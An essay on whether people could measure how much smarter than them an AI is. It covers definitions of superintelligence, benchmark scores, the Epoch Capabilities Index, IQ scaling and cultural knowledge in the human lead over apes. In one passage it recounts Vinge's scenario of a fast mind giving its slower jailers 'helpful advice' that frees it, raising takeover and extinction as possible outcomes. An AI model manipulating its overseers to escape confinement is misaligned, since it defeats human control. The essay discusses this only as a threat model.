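# Can people tell how much smarter than them a machine is?

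## What a gap between minds is and who is judging it

A capability gap is the difference in what two minds or systems can achieve, either overall or on a particular kind of task. Psychologists have long studied the gaps between children and adults and between humans and other animals. In that work, the more capable party, an adult human, did the measuring. Artificial intelligence (AI) may reverse these roles. Some AI systems already outperform human experts at certain kinds of intellectual work, and developers want them to do so at many more. Writers on the field call a system far beyond the best human minds a superintelligence. If such a system existed, people would want to know how far beyond them it was, and they would have to measure the gap as the less capable party.

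A researcher who gives a chimpanzee a puzzle is assessing a less capable mind. She made the puzzle and knows how to solve it, and when the animal fails she can often see why. People assessing a smarter machine would be weaker judges, meaning that they would be less capable than the mind they were assessing. A weaker judge may not know the right answers to the questions that matter, and may never think of the questions on which the stronger mind's lead is largest. Researchers depend mainly on observed behaviour for both animals and machines, according to *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems. A weaker judge can learn less from that behaviour.

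The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, suggests that people can misjudge a mind even when they are smarter than it. When someone asked for the sum of 14 and 12, Hans would tap a hoof 26 times, and many scientists believed that he could calculate. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been reading small, unconscious signals in people's faces. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who compares machine and human cognition, retells the story as a warning about AI in Quanta Magazine's interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

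She argues that impressive answers need to be tested with controlled experiments. But Pfungst also had the advantage of being able to do the sums himself. He could tell a right answer from a wrong one in every trial, and he knew enough about arithmetic and horses to suspect another explanation. (The scientists before him were also smarter than the horse, and they still got it wrong.) Unless they had some other way of checking answers, someone judging a machine smarter than themselves could run such experiments only on questions whose answers they already knew. Those questions cover only the part of the machine's ability that overlaps with the judge's own.

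### What "smarter than human" can mean

The best-known definitions of greater-than-human intelligence describe rather different gaps. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind that is equivalent to a human one but runs much faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. As an example, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's living. He left the question open but plainly expected the answer to be no, and added that the answer might be different if someone had first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

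Weak superhumanity can be measured by speed. One mind may be ten times or a million times as fast as another, and that multiple can be converted into work done. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) includes an illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a simulated human brain running a million times faster than a biological one could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, and a millionth of that is just under nine hours. Strong superhumanity has no similar measure. The dog example suggests that there is a gap that speed does not close, but it gives no way to measure its width.

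Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has three categories where Vinge had two. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Leo and Pablo, gives Bostrom's condition that its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly outstrip that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. To explain this last category, Bostrom too resorts to a comparison, with the difference between humans and other animals, or between people who have a certain cognitive capability and people who lack it.

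*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, shows how differently these leads behave using the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they can divide the work cleverly. It is not obvious what "ten times better in quality" would mean, since there are several ways to improve the quality of a mind and no agreed way to multiply it. A large company may be much cleverer than any one person at designing its shops and procedures over several months, but it reacts to a shoplifter no faster than the employee standing there. Saying that such a system is so many times smarter than a person would therefore be true for some tasks and badly wrong for others.

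Bostrom also distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly. Each kind of superintelligence might eventually build the others, so their indirect reach could be the same even though their direct reach differs. This makes the gap between a machine and people harder to estimate, because a system that seems only modestly smarter on today's tasks may be able to build one that is much smarter.

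David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wanted definitions exact enough to use as premises in an argument. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also assumes that speed and intelligence are separate, so a system that becomes faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent than before. Vinge would call an ordinary human mind sped up a million times weakly superhuman, and Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence, but Chalmers would not count it even as AI+. People using these different definitions could therefore agree on every fact about such a machine and still disagree about whether it was smarter than they are.

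To call a system AI+, a judge only has to rank it above the best human. To call it AI++, the judge has to compare the distance from mouse to human with the distance from human to machine, and a ranking doesn't measure distances. Chalmers argues that each generation of machines will design a more intelligent one until the steps add up to AI++. He concedes that if this argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that fit people's intuitions well enough. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means that judging the size of the gap still depends on intuition, and human intuitions about minds come from observing other people and less intelligent animals.

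In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview published by Arnold (2026), Tim Crane argues that the idea of intelligence is itself problematic. Chalmers's answer to this sort of objection is to drop the general notion and restate the argument with specific capacities that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. That seems the safer course here too. Much of what people want to know about a smarter machine concerns what it could do, and a capability gap on a stated kind of task makes sense even if "intelligence" names no single thing.

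### Ahead, at what, and by how much

Whether a system is ahead of people, on which tasks, and by how much are three separate questions, and discussions of AI often confuse them. If a machine proves a theorem that no human had been able to prove, it was ahead of humans on that theorem. The proof alone does not show how well the machine would run a school, or whether human mathematicians were a month or a century away from their own proof.

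Current AI makes the slide especially risky because its abilities are uneven. Researchers call this jagged intelligence, a term that suggests a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do (Bhatia, 2026, *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of AI going beyond human ability. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers since 1859, and in November 2026 it was proved with AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported that the proof had unnerved many people in the AI industry.

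In the same week a group at Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several leading models get these questions wrong. The paper tests 18 models on 544 such prompts, grouped into families of four closely related questions. On a single attempt the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly, and in every family they succeeded at least once. But on average they got through a whole family without a mistake only 85.8 per cent of the time. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers across the test involved visual perception, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

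Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly for their "shock value", meaning how surprising it is when a leading model fails, so the figures come from a search for weak spots and are a poor guide to how often a user would run into one. The best models can do this kind of task, since they succeed at some version of every question, but they are less reliable than people. Whether a machine is worse than an ordinary adult at counting mugs therefore depends on whether the judge scores its best attempt or its worst.

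People also find the weak spots in different places. The management scholar Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), judged it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, but still well behind people in important areas of many tasks. He added that this unevenness was harder to describe because it no longer came from simple errors. The mug-counting results suggest that simple errors have not gone away. But a weakness in the middle of expert work is harder for a judge to spot than a wrong count, because it may take an expert to notice it.

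*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to track such a profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. This would be a good way to show where a system is ahead, but it could show very little about how far ahead, because a system that narrowly beats everyone in the sample would get the same score as one that beats them all overwhelmingly. Burnell and colleagues also say that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, so even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

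Mitchell is more doubtful about what scores mean. She told Quanta Magazine that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence", trained on human language but learning and reasoning in ways that are not human, and that researchers should study it with the experimental methods psychologists developed for babies and animals. One reason is the old distinction between performance, which is how well a test-taker does on a test, and competence, which is what the test-taker is really able to do. A student who has memorised a solution can perform well without competence, while a competent student may freeze in the exam and perform badly. In one case Mitchell describes, an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams well, but it could also answer them without seeing the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions was enough. A judge who relied on that score would have credited the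 system with an ability it had not shown. A judge can also make the opposite error and underestimate a system, as an examiner might underestimate the student who freezes. That error is more serious for anyone worried about a machine's strength, since a system may be capable of more than it has displayed.

She also doubts that success in one field predicts success in the next. There is a saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy, and pure mathematics, which people regard as one of the highest forms of intelligence, may be one of the hard things that are easy for machines. She points out that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, that did not necessarily lead to progress in other fields. The analogy is weaker now, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models of 2026 write software and essays as well as proofs. Still, her caution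 applies to the size of a machine's lead over people, which may be enormous in one field and negative in another. I. J. Good, the statistician whose 1965 article began much of this discussion, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. By that definition, a single persistent weakness disqualifies a system, however far ahead it is in other fields.

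Her interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, called it a conceit to suppose that people, with their limited minds, could keep working out how ever larger systems work. Mitchell replied that the urge to understand is a human drive and hard to fight. That is a good reason for people to keep trying, but it doesn't settle whether they would succeed.

### Why the size matters

The size of the gap bears on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than to strength or sharp teeth, and the worry is that a machine with a large enough lead would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals. Vinge argued that nobody could safely confine such a system. He wrote that if you were locked in your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over some years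 of your own time you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes. His argument loses most of its force if the prisoner thinks only twice as fast as the guards, because they would have time to read the advice, argue about it and refuse. Chalmers notes that people care about an explosion of intelligence because particular capacities might grow with it, including the capacities to create weapons and to take over the world. Whether they would grow with it is, he says, a substantive question. A machine could be far ahead in mathematics and only slightly ahead, or behind, in the abilities that would make it dangerous.

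No one can estimate the gap until "how much smarter" is defined, and it may turn out that minds can be ranked but not measured. The comparison with apes, which Vinge, Bostrom and many others rely on, depends on how much of the human lead lies in the brain and how much in the customs, books, tools and other people that every human draws on. If a good deal of it lies outside the brain, a weaker mind with enough time and the right tools might follow a stronger one further than the dog example suggests. People can watch a machine win or lose, check its answers and give it tests, but it is not clear which of these shows the size of a lead and which shows only that there is one. How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. A guard deciding whether to open the door, for example, may need to know only that the prisoner is cleverer by at least a certain amount.

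## Order, distance and ratio in intelligence

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons their numbers support. Temperature can illustrate three of his types. Someone who feels bowls of water by hand can rank them from coldest to hottest. This is an ordinal scale, which gives the order without showing how much hotter one bowl is than another. Celsius is an interval scale, which also allows differences to be compared. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the steps stay equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10. Saying how many times hotter one thing is than another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the warmer water is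 about 3.5 per cent hotter.

People make all three kinds of claim about minds. "Smarter" requires only an order. "A bit smarter" and "a big leap" also require some idea of distance, since a lead is small or big only in comparison with other leads. "Ten times smarter" requires a true zero as well, and it isn't obvious what a mind with zero intelligence would be. Chalmers's AI+ is a claim about order, and his AI++ is a claim about distance.

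### Why scores give an order but not a distance

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody has a scale of AI capability that fixes distances. His premise is that claims about size need at least an interval scale. Someone who says that progress is speeding up, or that a new model is a big advance, is comparing one distance with another.

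His next premise is that nobody measures capability directly. People measure scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A score reflects how well a system answers that kind of question, which is only part of being good at, say, mathematics or software engineering. It is therefore only safe to assume that a higher score usually goes with more capability. The same gap in scores could reflect a small difference in capability on one part of the scale and a very large one on another. Lewis concludes that scores can show which of two systems is better, but not by how much.

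The premise about order needs the most scrutiny, but his examples make it plausible. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50 per cent better. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs on 1 per cent of its attempts would already be transformative, so the same ten-point gain could be trivial in one case and enormous in the other. Ratios do make sense for some abilities. Someone who takes twice as long as a professional sprinter to run 100 metres is about half as fast, because the time is very nearly what people mean by speed.

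The apparent size of a gap in ability can depend heavily on what one measures. Lewis points out that the footballer Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than a typical professional or kick the ball ten times harder, yet the best players' earnings and trophies can exceed a typical professional's by orders of magnitude. Perhaps players who are only slightly better win nearly all the prizes, or perhaps small advantages in many skills multiply. The gap between machines and people is ambiguous in the same way, because a machine might be only slightly better than people at each step of a research project and still make all the discoveries.

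Lewis compares a benchmark to a funhouse mirror, citing Lizka Vaintrob, who made a similar case in February 2026 but put more weight on how test-makers put a benchmark together. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 300 problems and a new model solves 60 more than the last one did. Its score rises by 20 percentage points whether it has become much better at mathematics or has picked up one technique that all 60 problems needed. If a test-maker includes many problems of about the same difficulty, progress will look sudden when models reach that level, and slow before and after it.

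IQ has the same weakness. In the classic procedure, psychologists count each person's correct answers, rank people by their totals, and then give each rank the score it would have if intelligence followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than about 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who does better than about 98 per cent gets 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because psychologists chose that curve. They could have chosen another and kept everyone in the same order. The zero is a convention too, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not 50 per cent smarter than average. (If psychologists had set the average at zero, that person would be infinitely smarter than average.)

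IQ is a particularly poor scale for a machine that is smarter than everyone, because an IQ is a converted rank among people and such a machine would always rank first. On the bell curve, an IQ of 200 belongs to about one person in 76 billion, and there are about eight billion people. A claim that a system has an IQ of 1,000 therefore has no clear meaning.

Lewis traces this complaint, which is older than AI benchmarks, to Joel Michell, a critic of psychometrics (the science of mental testing). Michell argues that psychometricians build into their models the presumption that mental traits are quantities. IQ still predicts school results and job performance reasonably well. Researchers can also use it in averages and regressions without serious error, partly because most of their conclusions are about order. A finding that one group scored higher than another would hold under almost any change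 to the spacing of the scale.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the nearest thing in AI to an IQ score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, produces it by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. The index uses a form of item response theory, which estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together, based on which questions each person answers correctly. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the theory originated in educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

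Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the statistical framework behind the index. They treated each benchmark as if it were one large question and used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply it separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. σ is the link function, which turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Here it is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve. When capability equals difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores.

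Epoch AI illustrates steepness with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI one of 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks separate models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range. Models well above that range all score close to 100 per cent, and those well below it close to 0.

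The formula does not fix the scale's zero or its unit. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every C and every D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved. Epoch AI sets the zero and unit by convention, with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the older scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and 1.97. GPT-5's score was thus 35 to 46 per cent higher than Claude's on the old scale and is 15 per cent higher on the current one, but neither percentage measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

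The highest score reported so far is 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 11 November 2026). The previous record was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that rate a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. This conversion assumes that a point is the same size everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI makes that assumption openly in its *FAQ*, which says that absolute scores are meaningless by themselves but that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150.

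### Where the distances come from

Lewis objects that the link function determines how far apart the models are. Suppose three models score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on the same benchmark. Under the S-shaped curve, a model's capability is the natural logarithm of its ratio of right to wrong answers. The three capabilities are then 0, about 1 and about 2, so the models are equally spaced. If a straight line replaces the curve, the scores and the ranking stay the same, but every percentage point counts equally, so the first gap, 23 points, is about one and a half times as large as the second, 15 points.

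An S-shaped curve and a straight line fit the benchmark results almost equally well. When Ho and colleagues refitted their data with a straight line that levels off at 0 and 100 per cent, it accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 per cent for the S-shaped curve.

Rescaling can even turn steady progress into exponential progress without changing any prediction. If each model is given a strength S = e^C and each benchmark a resistance T = e^D, the formula becomes the share right divided by the share wrong equals (S/T)^α. Each time C rises by one unit, S multiplies by about 2.7, so a graph of C against time may show a straight line while a graph of S curves steeply upwards. Someone who sees only one of these graphs may conclude that AI progress is steady, or that it is explosive, when the graphs differ only in which quantity is plotted.

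Lewis thinks the choice of link function is a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. When he replaced the ECI scores with simple ranks, the two correlated at about 0.97, so their graphs look much alike. The choice matters more for a model that scores close to 100 per cent on a benchmark. Epoch AI's current statistical method cannot handle a score of exactly 100 per cent, so it records such scores as 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the S-shaped curve puts a model that scores 99.9 per cent about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99 per cent only about 22 points above it. On a straight line there would be almost no difference between them. A model's other results make such estimates less extreme, but Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores still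 affects the index. This makes it harder to measure how far ahead a machine is, because a machine that is far ahead will have many perfect scores.

Lewis worries more that test-makers choose benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. That year, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and test-makers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Models good at reasoning may therefore have gained points partly because the newer tests favoured their strengths.

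In principle the formula can distinguish better models from steeper tests, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis calls that assumption dubious. He also admits that his evidence fits a real acceleration just as well, since the newer tests may be steeper and the formula may have corrected for that. Other measures of AI progress also sped up in 2024, though he suspects a similar cause. So it is uncertain how much faster AI improved after 2024, though nobody disputes that the later models are better.

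School testing is a discouraging precedent. To follow children over many years, examiners have to link easy tests for the youngest to hard tests for the oldest, which is called vertical scaling. Depending on the method, the gaps between children seem either to shrink or to grow sharply with age, and little in the data shows which is right. According to Lewis, ECI is a similar attempt with much weaker data. A test bank for people may have hundreds of questions, each tried on thousands of test-takers, while ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been run on only a minority of the benchmarks.

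Even the order depends somewhat on the mix of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. (Epoch later put Astra's overall score at 169; scores can shift whenever new results come in.) Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture what a model can do, and that they used one because it was the simplest thing to try. It worked rather well, since models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others. But someone who wanted a programmer and someone who wanted a mathematician could still have correctly ranked these two models in different orders.

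### Real intervals, but only for answering questions

One kind of item response theory, the Rasch model, does give true intervals. It gives every question the same steepness, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, however easy or hard. Elo ratings in chess use essentially the same equation. The index lacks this property because its benchmarks differ in steepness. The five points between Astra and Fable 5.2 should multiply the odds (the share right divided by the share wrong) by about 1.5 on a benchmark like WeirdML and by about 2.9 on one like ARC-AGI, so the size of the lead depends on the benchmark.

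Test-makers might, with a lot of work, assemble a set of AI benchmarks that all had the same steepness. Lewis grants that this could produce a real interval scale, but calls it "the right ruler for the wrong thing". The scale would measure how well models answer a certain set of questions, and it would be no clearer how that relates to being good at mathematics. Researchers can instead use a method called Mokken scaling, which drops the assumption that all questions share one shape of curve. This method works with almost any test but gives only an order.

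Michell noticed that the intervals in these models depend on mistakes. In a perfect set of questions, everyone above a certain ability would get a given question right and everyone below it would get it wrong. A test-taker who passed the ten easiest questions would then be better than one who passed only nine, but the results wouldn't show how far apart the ninth and tenth questions were, even though the test would seem to have improved. The results show distances only when people sometimes fail questions they usually pass, because the rate of failure shows how close a question is to the limit of their ability.

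Lewis answers that a perfectly sharp test may not be better, because a question with a sharp threshold gives only a yes or a no, while a success rate of, say, 70 per cent holds more information. This answer works only if mistakes reflect how close a question is to the test-taker's limit, which is open to doubt with AI. The models that miscounted coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* were not near the limit of their ability in any ordinary sense, since the best of them could do far harder things.

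### Gaps that no number of steps would close

All of this assumes that intelligence can, in principle, be placed on a number line. The mathematician Samuel Alexander doubts it. His paper *The Archimedean Trap* (2020) is mainly about the numerical rewards that developers use to train AI systems, but its reasoning also bears on measures of intelligence. Real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a line, have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of any fixed length, however short, will cover any distance.

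If minds lacked this property, there might be an endless series of possible minds, each significantly smarter than the one before, and another mind smarter than all of them. Suppose each mind gets a score, and every significant lead is worth at least one point. The hundredth mind then scores at least 99 points more than the first, and the scores keep rising without limit, so no number is left for the mind that is smarter than all of them. Shrinking the steps to half a point, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on would fit the whole series below a single number, but most of the significant leads would then look negligible on the scale.

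Nobody knows whether real minds are like this. Vinge's dog could be an example of such a gap, because Vinge suspected that no amount of extra time would add up to a human insight. Chalmers needs steps that do add up, or his series of ever more intelligent machines might go on for ever without reaching AI++. Alexander's argument still allows existing models to be scored, because anyone can put a finite list of minds in order and number them. But it puts in doubt the assumption that the distance to a very different mind must be some multiple of a familiar distance, such as the one between an average student and a brilliant one. If it isn't, "ten times smarter" doesn't describe that distance even roughly.

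### What judges can do without a ruler

People can often rank the gaps between things without a proper interval scale. Lewis, who is sceptical about nearly every number in this field, gives the example of democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. AI++ requires only a comparison of this kind, between the distance from mouse to human and the distance from human to machine, so Lewis's argument does not by itself rule it out.

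He also lists limits to this ability. People struggle to rank many small gaps of similar size, to compare very large gaps (is it further from China to Turkey, or from Turkey to Norway?), and to compare cases that fall short in different ways, such as Singapore and Serbia. Comparing a mouse, a human and a superintelligence involves both of the last two difficulties, because the gaps are huge and the machine would differ from a human in other ways than a human differs from a mouse.

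People's rankings of gaps can also conflict with the index. Ho and colleagues note that many people found the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they estimated that the later advance was larger, at about 1 unit against 0.6. They suggest that steady releases in between made the later advance less striking, or that they had too little data on the oldest models. Lewis thinks that the distances are artefacts of the method, in which case the conflict needs no explanation. Nobody has an independent measure that would settle the question, and users' impressions are not a very good one, because people notice sudden changes more than gradual ones.

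Lewis accepts that people know a little more than the order. Capability is surely closer to being proportional to ECI than to ECI raised to the power of 250, for instance. But he thinks that useful distances require a measure nearly identical to capability itself. This seems too strict for some purposes. If researchers could show that no part of the scale was stretched more than twice as much as any other, then a gap of 20 points would certainly represent a larger difference in capability than a gap of five, even though nobody could say exactly how much larger. Such a limit on the distortion would be enough for many decisions. But no one has established one, and it would be hardest to establish at the top of the scale, where the strongest machines are.

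Measures can also improve. Early thermometers had some of the same flaws. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people may want to measure. The two liquids also expand unevenly in different ways as they warm, so mercury and alcohol thermometers that are set to match at certain points disagree between them. No one could check the instruments against the true temperature, because there was no other way to measure it. In *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang describes how scientists solved this problem by using rough instruments to improve their theories, then using those theories to build better instruments.

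AI has some advantages as a subject for measurement, since models don't get tired and researchers can reset them and repeat a test as often as they like. Lewis still doubts that measuring intelligence will follow the history of measuring temperature. The various thermometers differed only by small distortions, while one measure of AI rises in a straight line and another rises exponentially. People also roughly agreed on what was hot and what was cold, and they agree less about AI. They could set their instruments by fixed points such as freezing and boiling water, but there are few such points for intelligence. Scientists also took a long time to learn to measure temperature, and people may want an answer about AI sooner than that.

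Some questions may be answerable without a scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, agree that intelligence is not one simple quantity. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from the book's website, they reply that a lead can still be decisive. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, they argue, yet humans have been to the moon and chimpanzees are nowhere near doing so. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible because nobody can measure intelligence. It shows that a gap can be too large to miss, but not how large a gap between a machine and people would be, or that it would resemble the one between people and chimpanzees. Humans also didn't reach the moon by brainpower alone, since the astronauts relied on mathematics, metallurgy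 and machines that other people had worked out over centuries.

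## How much of the human lead over apes is stored knowledge

The moon landing shows how far humans are ahead of chimpanzees, but the people who achieved it drew on centuries of other people's work. Part of the human lead comes from the mind itself, and the rest comes from an external knowledge store, the knowledge kept outside any single mind in customs, books, tools, software and other people. If the store accounts for most of the lead, then fairly similar minds can achieve very different things, and the human lead over apes is a poor guide to how far a machine's mind could exceed a human one.

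### The cultural account

In his book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of the human lead over apes to stored knowledge. Many animals learn from each other, but human culture is cumulative. Each generation inherits knowledge and adds to it, until people have skills and machines that no one could have invented alone.

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich argues that this process shaped human biology. Cooking does part of the work of digestion, so people have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size. He believes human brains tripled in size over the last two million years because people needed to acquire and organise what others knew about medicinal plants, houses and bone tools. Better learners preserved more know-how, and the more know-how there was, the more useful it was to learn well. Henrich thinks human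 brains are unusual mainly in how well they learn from other people. The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello (2007) similarly wrote that human thinking differs from that of other animals because people can learn through others and collaborate with them, not because they have greater individual brainpower.

Some of Henrich's evidence concerns only people. In Polynesia and Oceania, the more populous islands had more sophisticated fishing tools. Innovation in Britain rose after 1840, when anyone could send a letter for a penny, and it fell in the United States when Prohibition closed the saloons where people had swapped ideas. Brains can hardly have changed in these cases, so something else must be the cause, plausibly the flow of ideas between people. But we can't tell from these cases how much of the human lead over apes has the same cause.

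### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from reading and school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do.

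The reasoning behind the test is simple. If humans just have more computing power, as Tomasello and Moll (2010) later put it, the children should have differed from the apes by about the same amount on every type of task. They didn't. Herrmann and colleagues reported these percentages of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
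| Remembering where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Locating a reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Two tasks with very few trials account for much of the contrast. The stick task had a single trial and the copying task had three. Without the stick task, the children would lead the chimpanzees on physical tasks by about 73 per cent to 67. Without the copying task, their lead on social tasks would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. Their lead would still be larger on social tasks than on physical ones, but by less. Herrmann and colleagues themselves noted that the children also did better at physical tasks that involved hidden causes. They therefore conceded that the human speciality might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other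 people's thoughts.

Doing well on social tasks isn't enough to start a civilisation either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks, though they do worse on physical ones. Dogs have little or no cumulative culture.

Equal scores on physical tasks don't mean that adult human and chimpanzee minds would be equal, because the children were two and a half years old, while the chimpanzees were ten on average and much closer to maturity. Testing older children wouldn't settle the matter either. There may be no age at which a person has a mature mind and no culture, and a ten-year-old has already absorbed years of language, counting and schooling, whose effects nobody can subtract from the scores.

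### Explorers in the desert and tools in Tasmania

Adults who lack the knowledge they need come closer to the missing experiment. In 1860 Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills led an expedition from Melbourne across Australia. They got almost to the north coast with two companions, one of whom died on the way back. In April 1861 the other three reached their depot at Cooper Creek and found that the party guarding it had left that morning. The local people, the Yandruwandha, gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and pound nardoo themselves and ate a lot of it, but they kept getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers had probably missed some of the steps the Yandruwandha used to make it safe. Burke and Wills died within about three months. The third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha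 took him in.

This is one of Henrich's cases of European explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably. The explorers' adult human brains and good education could not replace local knowledge in the time they had. But they were also exhausted and short of food from the start, so the case is not a fair test of inventiveness. It makes it plausible that most human competence comes from stored knowledge, but it doesn't show how an unaided human compares with an unaided ape, since a chimpanzee stranded in that desert would presumably have died too.

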